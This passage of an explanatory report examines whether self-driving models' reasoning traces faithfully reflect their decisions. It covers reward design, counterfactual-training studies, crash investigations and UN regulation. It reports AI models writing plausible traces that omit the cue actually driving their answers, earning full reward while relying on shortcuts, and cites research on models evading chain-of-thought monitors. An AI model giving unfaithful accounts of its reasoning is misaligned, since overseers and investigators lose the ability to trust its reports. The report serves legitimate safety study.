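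The second term does encourage the model to use part of the trace. The labeller knew what the driver did next, so the word "stop" in the trace helps to predict the path. Once the trace contains "stop", adding "because of the pedestrian" does little to improve that prediction, so a model can learn to follow the decision in its text and ignore the reason.

*Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model trained only by imitation may cite causes that aren't in the scene or write explanations that contradict its path. A final stage of reinforcement learning therefore adds three rewards:

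- **Reasoning quality:** another reasoning model compares the trace with the labelled one and gives it 0 to 5 points, with 5 for a full match in behaviour and causes.
- **Consistency:** a program reduces the planned path to coarse actions, such as braking or steering left, and gives 1 point if they match the behaviour described in the trace and 0 if they don't.
- **Path quality:** the model earns more for a better planned path.

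This stage raised the reasoning score by 45 per cent and consistency by 37 per cent, *Alpamayo-R1* reports.

A model can get a high reasoning score for explaining a driving decision it didn't make. On a benchmark of unfamiliar driving scenes, NVIDIA lists a score of 0.433 for its largest driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, and 0.502 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. The general-purpose model scored higher, so the benchmark mainly measures how well a model can describe the reasons a competent driver would have.

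### Why consistency is not yet faithfulness

Suppose a model trained in this way brakes for painted stripes. At an ordinary crossing it writes "stop for the pedestrian" and plans a stop. The trace matches the label, so the model earns 5 points for reasoning. It also earns the point for consistency, because the text and the path both involve stopping, and the path is good. The model receives the highest reward on all three counts, so the training does not correct its reliance on the stripes. The model wrote the words because of the pedestrian and braked because of the stripes, but the words and the braking agree because pedestrians and stripes usually appear together.

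There are two ways in which the trace could be faithful. It could be a step in the decision, in which case replacing it would change the plan. An examiner can test this by keeping the images x fixed and comparing

A(x, do(T = t)) with A(x, do(T = t′))

where t names a pedestrian on the crossing and t′ describes the crossing as clear. The trace could also report the internal state that produced the decision without influencing the decision itself, much as the Tesla's display showed the speed limit it had read. To test that, the examiner removes the cue named in the trace from the scene and checks whether the action changes. The consistency reward involves neither test.

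Training for consistency is still worthwhile. If a trace contains "yield to the pedestrian" but the car is planned to speed up, either the text or the plan is wrong, and a simple program can search millions of drives for such cases. A consistency check can rule out some unfaithful traces, but a trace that passes may still be unfaithful.

We should also be wary of requiring the plan to follow the text in every case. If the trace wrongly describes a crossing as clear, a car that always follows its trace will drive on, even with a pedestrian in full view of its cameras.

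### Whether the plan depends on the text

Alpamayo's design lets the reasoning trace influence the planned path but does not require it to. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that produces the path has access to everything the language model has processed, including the images, the car's past motion and the trace. Information about a pedestrian can therefore reach that part directly from the images or through the trace.

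Driving results suggest that the reasoning helps. On difficult cases, *Alpamayo-R1* planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only paths. In closed-loop simulation it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. (NVIDIA's later summary gives 35 per cent for close encounters.) These gains could be enough for a regulator interested only in outcomes, but they do not show that the plans depend on the text. Learning to write about pedestrians may have taught the network to recognise them better, and it would then keep much of the benefit even if the text did not affect its plans while driving. To find out whether the text matters, researchers would need to remove or replace it in a model that has already learned to write it.

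In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by training vision-language models to reason in words before planning, then varying the information the models had. Removing information about the car's own motion and the navigation instructions greatly reduced plan quality, while removing the reasoning made only a small difference. They concluded that the reasoning was probably a by-product of training and not a step towards the plan. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Hayeon Oh and Donghwan Lee of KAIST cite similar evidence from the benchmark CausalDriveBench (2026), where models that answered questions about causes more accurately did not plan more accurate paths. This evidence is weaker because it compares different models and doesn't show what any single model's plan depends on.

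In a car on the road, the trace may come from a different model than the one driving, because developers compress the large Alpamayo models into smaller ones for use in vehicles. NVIDIA also offers the large models for grading the small ones. When a large model generates a trace about a small model's drive, the trace is an outside interpretation of the small model's behaviour, even if the large model's traces faithfully describe its own plans.

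### Oh and Lee's test with accident videos

Oh and Lee studied the effects of training a model to reason counterfactually about accidents. Before choosing an action, the model writes a question, such as "what if the pedestrian had not ignored the signal?", and an answer, in this case that there would have been no collision. Developers have promoted this kind of reasoning as a way to teach models about causes.

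They collected 8,005 videos of accidents and normal driving and used 1,344 of them for testing. They trained five open vision-language models, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, in two versions each. Both versions described the scene and then chose to stop, slow down or keep going, but only one wrote the counterfactual question and answer in between. The table shows how often each model's first answer was correct, without and with the counterfactual text:

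| Model | Should stop | Should slow down | Should keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4% → 26.2% | 29.2% → 24.9% | 78.0% → 67.2% |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3% → 26.5% | 22.8% → 26.2% | 83.2% → 78.8% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1% → 27.8% | 25.4% → 27.4% | 74.3% → 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7% → 45.7% | 38.2% → 36.7% | 59.3% → 45.1% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9% → 30.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% | 69.7% → 53.8% |

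All five models became better at recognising when to stop and worse at recognising when to keep going. Keeping going was correct in half of the test videos, so Qwen2.5-VL-3B's overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from about 45 to 43 per cent. A model that always chose to keep going would have scored 50 per cent.

On videos of normal driving, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 69 per cent of cases with the counterfactual text, compared with 25 per cent without it. Failing to stop is usually worse than stopping unnecessarily, but a car that braked that often would be unusable and would endanger the traffic behind it.

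The shift also persisted after further training with reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gap in correct stops between the two versions was 24 percentage points both before and after the standard method, and 31 points after a variant of it. Because part of the reward was for stopping when necessary, Oh and Lee repeated the standard training without that part, and the gap shrank to about 18 points.

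If the counterfactual text had taught the models to identify causes, they should have relied more on the object that caused the accident. The attention maps did not change, so they provide no evidence of this. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the regions linked to its decision overlapped with that object by about 20 per cent in both versions.

Oh and Lee then masked part of the video before the collision and recorded how often the decision changed. These are the results for the versions with counterfactual text, before reinforcement learning:

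| Model | Cause of the accident masked | Another object masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 49.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| InternVL2-2B | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 38.2% | 37.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

People who took the same test changed their decisions mostly when the cause was hidden. Among the models, only InternVL2-2B changed its decisions more often in that case, and only slightly. Its version without the counterfactual text showed a similar difference. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B without the text, all three rates were about 46 per cent, so the text made that model's decisions less stable but no more sensitive to the cause.

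Some of the decision changes counted in the high rates for masked background may be random, because a model that samples its answers may give two different ones for the same video. The proper baseline is how often the decision changes without a mask. Random changes could hide a small effect of masking the cause, but probably not one as clear as people showed.

The text seemed to influence the decisions, even though it wasn't tied to the cause. Oh and Lee removed the counterfactual part from reference answers and measured the probability that each version of a model assigned to the rest. The versions trained with counterfactual text assigned it a lower probability, which Oh and Lee take as a sign that these models depend on the missing part. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained to write seven items will assign a lower probability to an answer with only five,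 whether or not its decision depends on the other two.

A further test added sentences to the input for videos of normal driving. Sentences about hazards led Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual reasoning to stop or slow down in 72 per cent of cases, and harmless sentences in 79 per cent. If the model were responding to the meaning of the sentences, it should have reacted more often to the hazards, as the version without counterfactual reasoning did (33 per cent for hazards, 28 per cent for harmless sentences). Harmless text should not make a car brake, so this is a failure of invariance, like the effect of explanation length in CARE-Drive.

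Oh and Lee examined planned paths on an existing dataset of ordinary driving. When the model was trained with counterfactual reasoning, the share of plans that moved at least 30 centimetres sideways fell from 9 to 3 per cent. In left turns, where the human driver had moved at least that far, it fell from 30 to 11 per cent. On recordings of mostly straight driving, turning less can lower the average path error and make the reasoning seem helpful.

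The study's models are small and performed poorly even without the counterfactual text. Its three coarse actions can't show whether a model brakes at the right moment or leaves enough room. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, wrote the labels, and people who checked 100 of them found 86 usable. Oh and Lee doubt that their findings carry over to closed or specialised systems, so the results can't be applied directly to Alpamayo, which was trained on different traces and with a reward for consistency. The results do show that a model can learn to write about causes without its decisions becoming more sensitive to them.

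### Unfaithful traces in general language models

Research has found the same problem in general language models. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used a text version of matched scenarios, giving models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

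Both models are now old, and a hint in an exam question is very different from a cue on the road, such as a pedestrian. But the experiment shows that a detailed, coherent trace can still leave out the cue that determined the answer.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave a more hopeful account in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguished text that rationalises an answer from text the model uses to work it out. When they made tasks hard enough that the models needed to write out the steps, the text revealed much more about what the models were doing.

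For driving, this suggests that traces will be most informative in complicated scenes. It may take several steps of reasoning to work out how to pass a lorry that is blocking the lane while a construction worker waves traffic through. Ordinary end-to-end models stop for pedestrians without writing anything, so a trace at a simple crossing is especially likely to be a rationalisation.

### Checking traces with matched scenarios

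An examiner can learn much more from a trace in a scene where the shortcut and the right cue call for different actions than from another sensible trace at an ordinary crossing. A car that brakes for stripes rather than pedestrians will stop at an empty crossing and write a trace there too. If the trace gives a pedestrian as the reason, the examiner can see that there isn't one. If it gives the painted crossing as the reason, the examiner has found the shortcut in a single run.

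Repeating this with many cues gives two measures of faithfulness. The first is what share of the cues named in the traces change the car's behaviour when removed. The second is what share of the cues that change the car's behaviour are named in the traces. A model that writes "pedestrian" but brakes for stripes scores low on both. Chen and colleagues' figures of 25 and 39 per cent are examples of the second measure. This measure is more important for finding shortcuts, but it is harder to establish because it covers only the cues that the examiner has thought of changing.

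## Recording what the vehicle perceived and reconstructing crashes

Besides a written trace, a car can record what its software detected, when, and what it did next. Crash investigators usually want this plainer data. It can show that the car missed the right cue, but it is much less useful for showing that the car used a cue it had detected.

### The Molly problem

The Molly problem is a thought experiment from a focus group on AI for driving at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving car with nobody in it hits her. There are no witnesses, and the question is what should happen next. Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the group, explained in Swissinfo's *On the road to regulating self-driving cars* that the problem was meant to make people think about what information a driving system needs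 to record.

The group asked the public what they would expect of the software. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), in the volume on practical demonstrators, gives these answers among others:

| Would you expect the software to... | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| be aware of the collision | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| recall when it identified the risk of a collision | 93% | 6% | 1% |
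| recall whether it detected Molly | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| recall whether it detected her as a human | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| recall what it did to reduce the danger | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| recall similar details of near misses | 88% | 5% | 7% |

In addition, 72 per cent expected a ban on software that couldn't recall such things (73 per cent in other ITU publications).

These figures are weak evidence of public opinion. The answers date from 11 to 20 October 2020, and AI for Good's *Self-driving cars* mentions 300 responses to a survey circulated before an ITU panel discussion. Anyone could take part online, so people interested in the subject were probably overrepresented. The questions also didn't mention costs. ITU's volume on ethics and law, *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), describes a related study in which people strongly preferred cars that stop, call the police and record the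 accident, but were less willing to pay for the equipment.

The survey is more useful as a list of questions for an investigator. The questions all concern what the software detected and did, but none covers whether the car braked because it had detected Molly.

### A common format for the car's model of its surroundings

Investigators need comparable data to answer the same questions for every make of car. The focus group proposed that each system convert its world model, the internal representation of where the car and other road users are, into a standard format. According to ITU's *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023), a separate program would then use this data to assess how safely the car was driving. Developers could keep their own internal formats.

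The specification volume of ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022) lists fields for the car itself that include speed, heading and acceleration. For every other road user, the only compulsory fields are the time of measurement and two position coordinates. Speed, classification and the software's confidence that the object exists are all optional. A developer could therefore comply with the format and still be unable to say whether the car had detected Molly as a human.

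The optional fields make sense for simple driver-assistance systems, which may not classify objects. For a robotaxi, leaving out the classification would remove some of the most useful evidence.

The focus group had planned to try out the format at three sites, in the Netherlands, Singapore and London, but for practical reasons it only described what the sites already did. According to ITU's entry in a register of regulatory documents, an ITU expert presented the group's results to a UN working party on vehicle rules in January 2023. An entry in ITU's work programme, last updated in September 2024, lists the format as "under study".

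### Digital Commentary Driving

Police drivers in Britain train by describing hazards aloud as they drive. The instructor learns what they have noticed, what they expect to happen and what they plan to do about it. Reed, Balcombe and colleagues (2021), in *A review of CAV safety benchmarking*, proposed a machine counterpart called Digital Commentary Driving. The car would not produce sentences. It would continuously output standard data about four stages of driving:

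| Stage | Examples of the data |
|---|---|
| Perception | When the car detected each object, how it classified it, how far away it was and where it was likely to go, with confidence intervals |
| Decision | Which goals came first, and which objects the car treated as the main hazards |
| Reaction | The planned path and target speed |
| Feedback | The closest distance to each object, and any broken traffic rule with the basis for breaking it |

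Reed and colleagues estimate that the data would take up about a megabyte per hour of driving. The decision data would go further than the Molly questions, because it would show whether the car had treated the pedestrian as a reason to slow down. The proposal assumes that any automated car must calculate this information anyway, so developers would only have to export it. However, the report acknowledges that some of the processing may be inaccessible if it relies on machine learning.

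A record based on the car's own perception also includes any errors in that perception. Reed and colleagues point out that if a car fails to detect that a light is red, it will not record that it ran the light. Some of their interviewees suggested using outside observers or roadside equipment to catch such cases.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the proposal in June 2021. BSI's *Digital Commentary Driving* (2021) names the UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles as the proposal's sponsor. It remains a proposal, separate from any legal duty to store data. In MotorPro's *How do we keep AVs safe on the road?*, published after the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Nick Reed was still describing what companies "would" have to share. He also cautioned that the data alone would not define careful and competent driving.

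### The Uber crash in Tempe

Investigations of real crashes show how much such data can reveal. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

The Uber car's data showed that its software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly changed her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the history of her movement, so it had trouble predicting that she would cross into the car's path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to avoid braking for false alarms.

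The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to the absence of a crosswalk, because Uber's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere else. The software was similar to the hypothetical car that stops for pedestrians only on crosswalk stripes, which would pass every test at a marked crossing.

Whether the car recognised the pedestrian as a human therefore mattered a great deal. An investigator who knew only when the car detected an object would have missed this part of the explanation. The data did not explain everything, though. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management.

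### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise's recall report to NHTSA said the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a minor side impact, so the manoeuvre would have been reasonable if the software had been right. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that one of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's lower legs in view throughout, but the software didn't track them.

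The car registered a collision, so it would have met the first expectation in the Molly survey. But the important facts were what kind of collision it had registered and whether it still registered a person nearby.

The case also shows that a good record helps little if investigators don't receive all of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the pull-over, which Cruise disputed. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging.

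### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Officials in Texas then counted at least 19 illegal passes in Austin since the start of the school year. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a recall in December.

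By late January 2026, Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the evidence came from cameras on the buses. This independent source matters because a car that fails to register a bus's signals may not record the violation either.

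In one of the later incidents, on 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

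From the video alone, an observer would probably have concluded that the car had failed to recognise the signals. The message log shows that the car had at least considered that the bus might be signalling, and that a person gave it the wrong answer. The log doesn't show why the car was unsure. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that other vehicles passing the bus had prompted the question. If so, the car was using other vehicles' behaviour as evidence about the signals, which is risky when those vehicles are passing illegally.

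Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo had also met the school district in December to discuss collecting data on different light patterns. The meeting suggests the company suspected its software didn't recognise some patterns reliably, but it doesn't establish which cue failed in any particular incident.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which cites the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

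The update may still have made a difference. If an update cut the failure rate by 60 per cent but the cars then met four times as many stopped buses, ten incidents before the update would be followed by 16 after it, a majority of the total. Without the number of encounters, nobody can calculate the rate. Still, the later incidents show that the update did not fully solve the problem. The problem did not show up in Waymo's general crash record, because none of the Austin incidents known by January had involved a collision.

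### A real case close to the Molly problem

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that its software had detected her as soon as she began to emerge and that the car had braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

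According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately and a remote agent called the emergency services. This covers several of the Molly questions. But the company supplied both the time of detection and the model used for the comparison with a human driver. NHTSA is also asking how the car was meant to behave in a school zone at drop-off time, which the time of detection can't settle. Other children and a crossing guard were in the area, and a careful driver might have slowed down before any child ran out.

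### Whether the object list of an end-to-end model is part of the decision

In Uber's system, the object list was an input to the planning software, so an error in the list could explain an error in the plan. An end-to-end model may produce its list as an extra output. In simplified form,

h = E(x), list = O(h), path = P(h)

where x is the sensor data, E the shared part of the network, h its internal representation, O the part that outputs objects and P the part that plans. The list is not an input to P. An investigator could find Molly on the list, correctly labelled and with the right time of detection, even if she had no effect on the planned path. The premise of Digital Commentary Driving, that the car must already be using the data it reports, does not hold for such a model.

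Developers can reply that both outputs come from the same representation, h. Training adjusts E for both tasks, so h has to contain information about pedestrians, which the planner can use. That makes the list more relevant than a separate detector's output, but a network can hold information that it doesn't use for driving, as TransFuser++ did on the blocked road.

The list is therefore better evidence when something is missing from it. If O normally detects pedestrians reliably but left Molly out, E probably failed to represent her clearly, and the planner is unlikely to have responded to her. If she is on the list, the planner still may not have used that information.

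The planner could instead depend only on the list, so that path = P(list). The record would then contain everything the planner received. This brings back the main drawback of modular systems, which is that the planner cannot use anything missing from the list. The planner might also ignore an entry, so the investigator would have to delete Molly from the list and run the planner again to see whether she affected the path.

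### Replaying the logged scene

Replay avoids the problem by running the driving model itself instead of relying on its reports. Engineers feed the recorded sensor data back into the same version of the software and can then inspect any part of the network, including parts that nobody logged at the time.

To replay the scene, engineers need the images, the software version and the network's memory of earlier frames at the point where the replay starts. They first run the scene unchanged and check that the car makes the same decision. If it doesn't, either something is missing from the log or the software's output varies from run to run. If the output varies, the engineers have to repeat the replay and compare how often the car brakes.

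Sensor data also takes up far more space than a list of objects. Eight cameras with two million pixels each, at three bytes per pixel and ten frames a second, produce 480 megabytes of uncompressed data a second, compared with about a megabyte an hour for Digital Commentary Driving. A car could keep just the last 30 seconds, about 14 gigabytes, and save them permanently after a collision or near miss. But if the car failed to detect the event, such as hitting Molly, it would overwrite the evidence.

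After the Tempe crash, Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software and told the NTSB that the new version would have detected Herzberg 88 metres away and started braking about four seconds before the impact. This is useful evidence that the revision dealt with that scene, but it provides little evidence about other scenes because the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent.

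A replay also becomes less accurate once the car departs from its recorded behaviour. If the new software brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car should be 3 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 12 metres behind after two, but the images still show the view from the recorded position. The first decision to brake is therefore the most reliable result. Engineers have to rebuild the scene in a simulator to find out what would have happened next.

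### Changing one element of the replay

An unchanged replay reproduces the behaviour without identifying its cause. For that, engineers can turn the log into a matched scenario by changing one element and comparing

A(x, m, v) with A(x′, m, v)

where x is the recorded scene, x′ the same scene with one change, m the network's memory at the start and v the software version. For the Austin bus on 12 January, the changes might be:

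| Change | What a different response would show |
|---|---|
| The agent answers "Yes" | The wrong answer caused the car to set off |
| No other vehicles pass the bus | The car's doubt depended on what other drivers did |
| The red lights flash in a more common pattern | The original pattern was hard for the software to recognise |
| The stop arms stay folded, with the lights still flashing | The car relied on the arms as well as the lights |

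The first change is easy because the answer is a short message. The others require edited images, and the network may react to a flaw in the editing. Engineers also have to make each change in every frame and start the replay before the element first appears. If they remove a pedestrian from only the last second, the network may still retain information about her from earlier frames and brake for her.

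If the agent's answer and the passing vehicles were each enough to make the car set off, the engineers would have to make both changes to keep it waiting.

The same method works on drives in which nothing went wrong, the kind Braisher asked about. A developer could draw 200 stops for pedestrians at random from its logs, leave out those with a red light or another good reason to stop, and replay the rest without the pedestrian. If the car still planned to stop in a third of them, those stops had not depended on the pedestrian, even though each had looked like a pass. Yang and colleagues did something similar with public recordings and research models. A fleet operator has far more recordings, made by its own sensors, and the exact software that was driving.

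## What regulators ask for now

Each market's law determines whether a developer has to run such replays or show in any other way why a car acted. The most important new rules come from WP.29, the forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) where governments agree on vehicle standards. On 24 June 2026 it approved two instruments on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. They have the same technical requirements but differ in legal force.

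### When the two UN instruments take effect

Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, voted on 24 June to establish the GTR, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that collects WP.29's documents. But a GTR is only a template, and no manufacturer has to follow it until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to begin that process, and a party that decides against it gives WP.29 its reasons in writing.

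Regulation No. 185 will bind manufacturers in the countries that apply it, but it is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation, which it still called a draft. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption, probably at the end of January 2027. A country may accept the regulation but delay applying it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" for entry into force, which doesn't match the legal notice.

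Countries that apply the regulation will recognise each other's approvals, so one authority's approval can allow a car to be sold in many countries. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also covered an authority that accepts another's approval. The British representative answered that they covered only the granting authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If that authority misses a shortcut, the others may have no occasion to look for it.

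Both instruments cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain. Some need no human at all. Others can ask the driver to take over, but they still count as automated driving because nobody has to watch the road while the system is engaged.

Driver assistance falls under separate rules, chiefly UN Regulation No. 171, which entered into force in September 2024 (UNECE, 2024). With assistance, an attentive driver can brake when the software responds to the wrong cue. The older Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, belongs with automated driving, although some sources, such as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), list it with driver assistance.

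### What a manufacturer has to supply

An automated car has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The instruments do not prescribe a fixed set of tests to prove this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

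For Braisher's question, reviewing a manufacturer's reasoning is better than a fixed list of tests, which a car that relies on painted stripes might pass. The authority can ask how the manufacturer ruled out that reliance, but much then depends on whether the reviewer thinks to ask.

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks over the whole life of the driving system. These procedures are subject to audit. An auditor could check, for instance, that the developer runs matched scenarios on every release, but an audit can't show that the procedures caught every shortcut.

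Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and their test environments, including virtual tools, must meet credibility criteria. These requirements address the worry that a system that passes in simulation may still fail on the road. Regulators will audit each manufacturer's choice of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

The drafters considered in some detail which situations to cover. When the group Sentient Futures proposed in May 2026 to count animals as road users, experts replied that an annex already lists animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such lists help because a model may never have learned about animals. But a list can include every kind of pedestrian in every kind of weather and still place them all on marked crossings, so that tests based on it can't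 show whether the model is responding to the pedestrian or the crossing. An auditor who checks only that the foreseeable situations are covered will not notice this problem.

Developers bring this evidence together in a safety case. A developer might claim that its car does not hit pedestrians at urban crossings in daylight, and support this with 10,000 simulated crossings without a collision and an argument that the simulator is realistic. A more careful developer would also claim that the car stops because of the pedestrian, and support this with matched scenarios. Both safety cases contain the claims, arguments and evidence that the rules require, but only the second does much to rule out a car that stops for the crossing's stripes instead of the pedestrian.

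A type-approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185. Under the GTR, a designated assessor may review it instead, depending on the country. NHTSA's summary of the draft GTR has six headings, ranging from the driving task to monitoring after deployment, but none of them is a duty to show what caused a car's behaviour. A reviewer who wants such evidence would have to ask for it as part of the safety case. The draft does include a statement on artificial intelligence, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a proposal from the industry associations CLEPA and OICA to clarify it. Most of the detailed work on artificial intelligence has gone to a separate UN group.

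Vehicles must also carry a data storage system for investigators and authorities. In May 2026 the drafting group proposed storing images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the responsible working party adopted a revised version of its amendments. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so this window would have covered the whole period in which it kept reclassifying her. The images would show what the software could have detected, but engineers would still have to replay the scene to find out how the software interpreted it.

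Finally, manufacturers have to monitor their cars in service and report significant safety events. The European Commission has been studying which measurements would give early warning. It distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses. On an American collection of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, it tested how well two simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving:

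| Indicator | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Distance to the vehicle ahead | 0.883 |
| Time to collision | 0.832 |

The area under the curve is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator would score 1. The results appear in a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

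Near misses are more common than crashes, so they can reveal a bad software update sooner. They can also help engineers find a shortcut the software has learned, for instance if many of them occur at crossings with worn paint. But both indicators measure only how vehicles move, so a car that relies on a shortcut will look normal until the shortcut fails.

### How authorities are to check the evidence

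Authorities can run their own tests, and a spring 2026 draft of the UN guidance covers what it calls confirmatory testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The name suggests that these tests check the manufacturer's evidence rather than replace it, which is sensible because an authority can't repeat millions of simulated runs. But a small number of randomly chosen tests can easily miss a shortcut. If a shortcut makes a car fail in 5 per cent of crossing scenes, ten scenes drawn at random have only a 40 per cent chance of including a failure. An authority with time for ten tests would do better to choose scenes in which the suspected shortcut and the right cue call for different actions.

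The full Guidance and Interpretation Document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the requirements in the same way. It covers what counts as evidence for each requirement, how to structure a safety case and how to approach different test environments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the version dated 13 November 2026 went to WP.29's session of 16 to 20 November and could be adopted in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 may therefore enter into force about two months before its guidance is final. Some governments had wanted to finish the guidance sooner, but others objected that changing the timetable could disrupt their national consultations.

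The regulation also has gaps that the guidance may not be able to fill. In a paper of 30 September 2026, the UK compared the sections that set requirements with the section on how authorities assess them. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the UK found requirements with no specific assessment provision, as well as assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. The UK left open whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section.

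Where a requirement has no matching assessment, each authority has to decide for itself what evidence would satisfy it, and because of mutual recognition the least demanding answer could spread. The European Commission has also said that more work is needed on generating evidence for safety cases and on testing whether a safety case is suitable.

Another British paper, on remote support, proposes first agreeing on categories such as remote driving and remote assistance. In remote assistance, a person supplies information while the automated system keeps driving. The paper then suggests possible new requirements for how a system performs when expected support does not arrive. The Austin school-bus case shows why a reviewer would want these points settled. The Waymo car drove on after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. If the agent had answered correctly, the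 car would presumably have waited, and a reviewer who saw only a record of its motion would have credited the software with recognising the signals.

Authorities may also begin to learn from each other's scenarios. In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles created a task force on exchanging scenario-related information, and GlobalAutoRegs lists its first meeting for 17 December. If one country discovers that a type of car stops only for painted crossings, others could test for the same fault. Governments have not yet settled what the task force will deliver.

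### End-to-end systems and the second phase

Japan has made the most direct attempt to deal with opaque driving models in these rules. In October 2026, it presented a paper on end-to-end systems to the group that drafts the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan accepts that such systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find the root cause of an accident.

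These concerns need different remedies. Limited visibility is the hardest to fix, because explanations drawn from a network need checking and a system's written reasoning may have little to do with its plan. Reproducibility is easier to achieve, because a developer with complete logs can replay a decision, repeatedly if the software's output varies.

Replays with one element changed can also help investigators find root causes, if the developer gives them access. A rule requiring developers to store data and support replays could therefore address much of the second and third concerns, even if the first remains unsolved.

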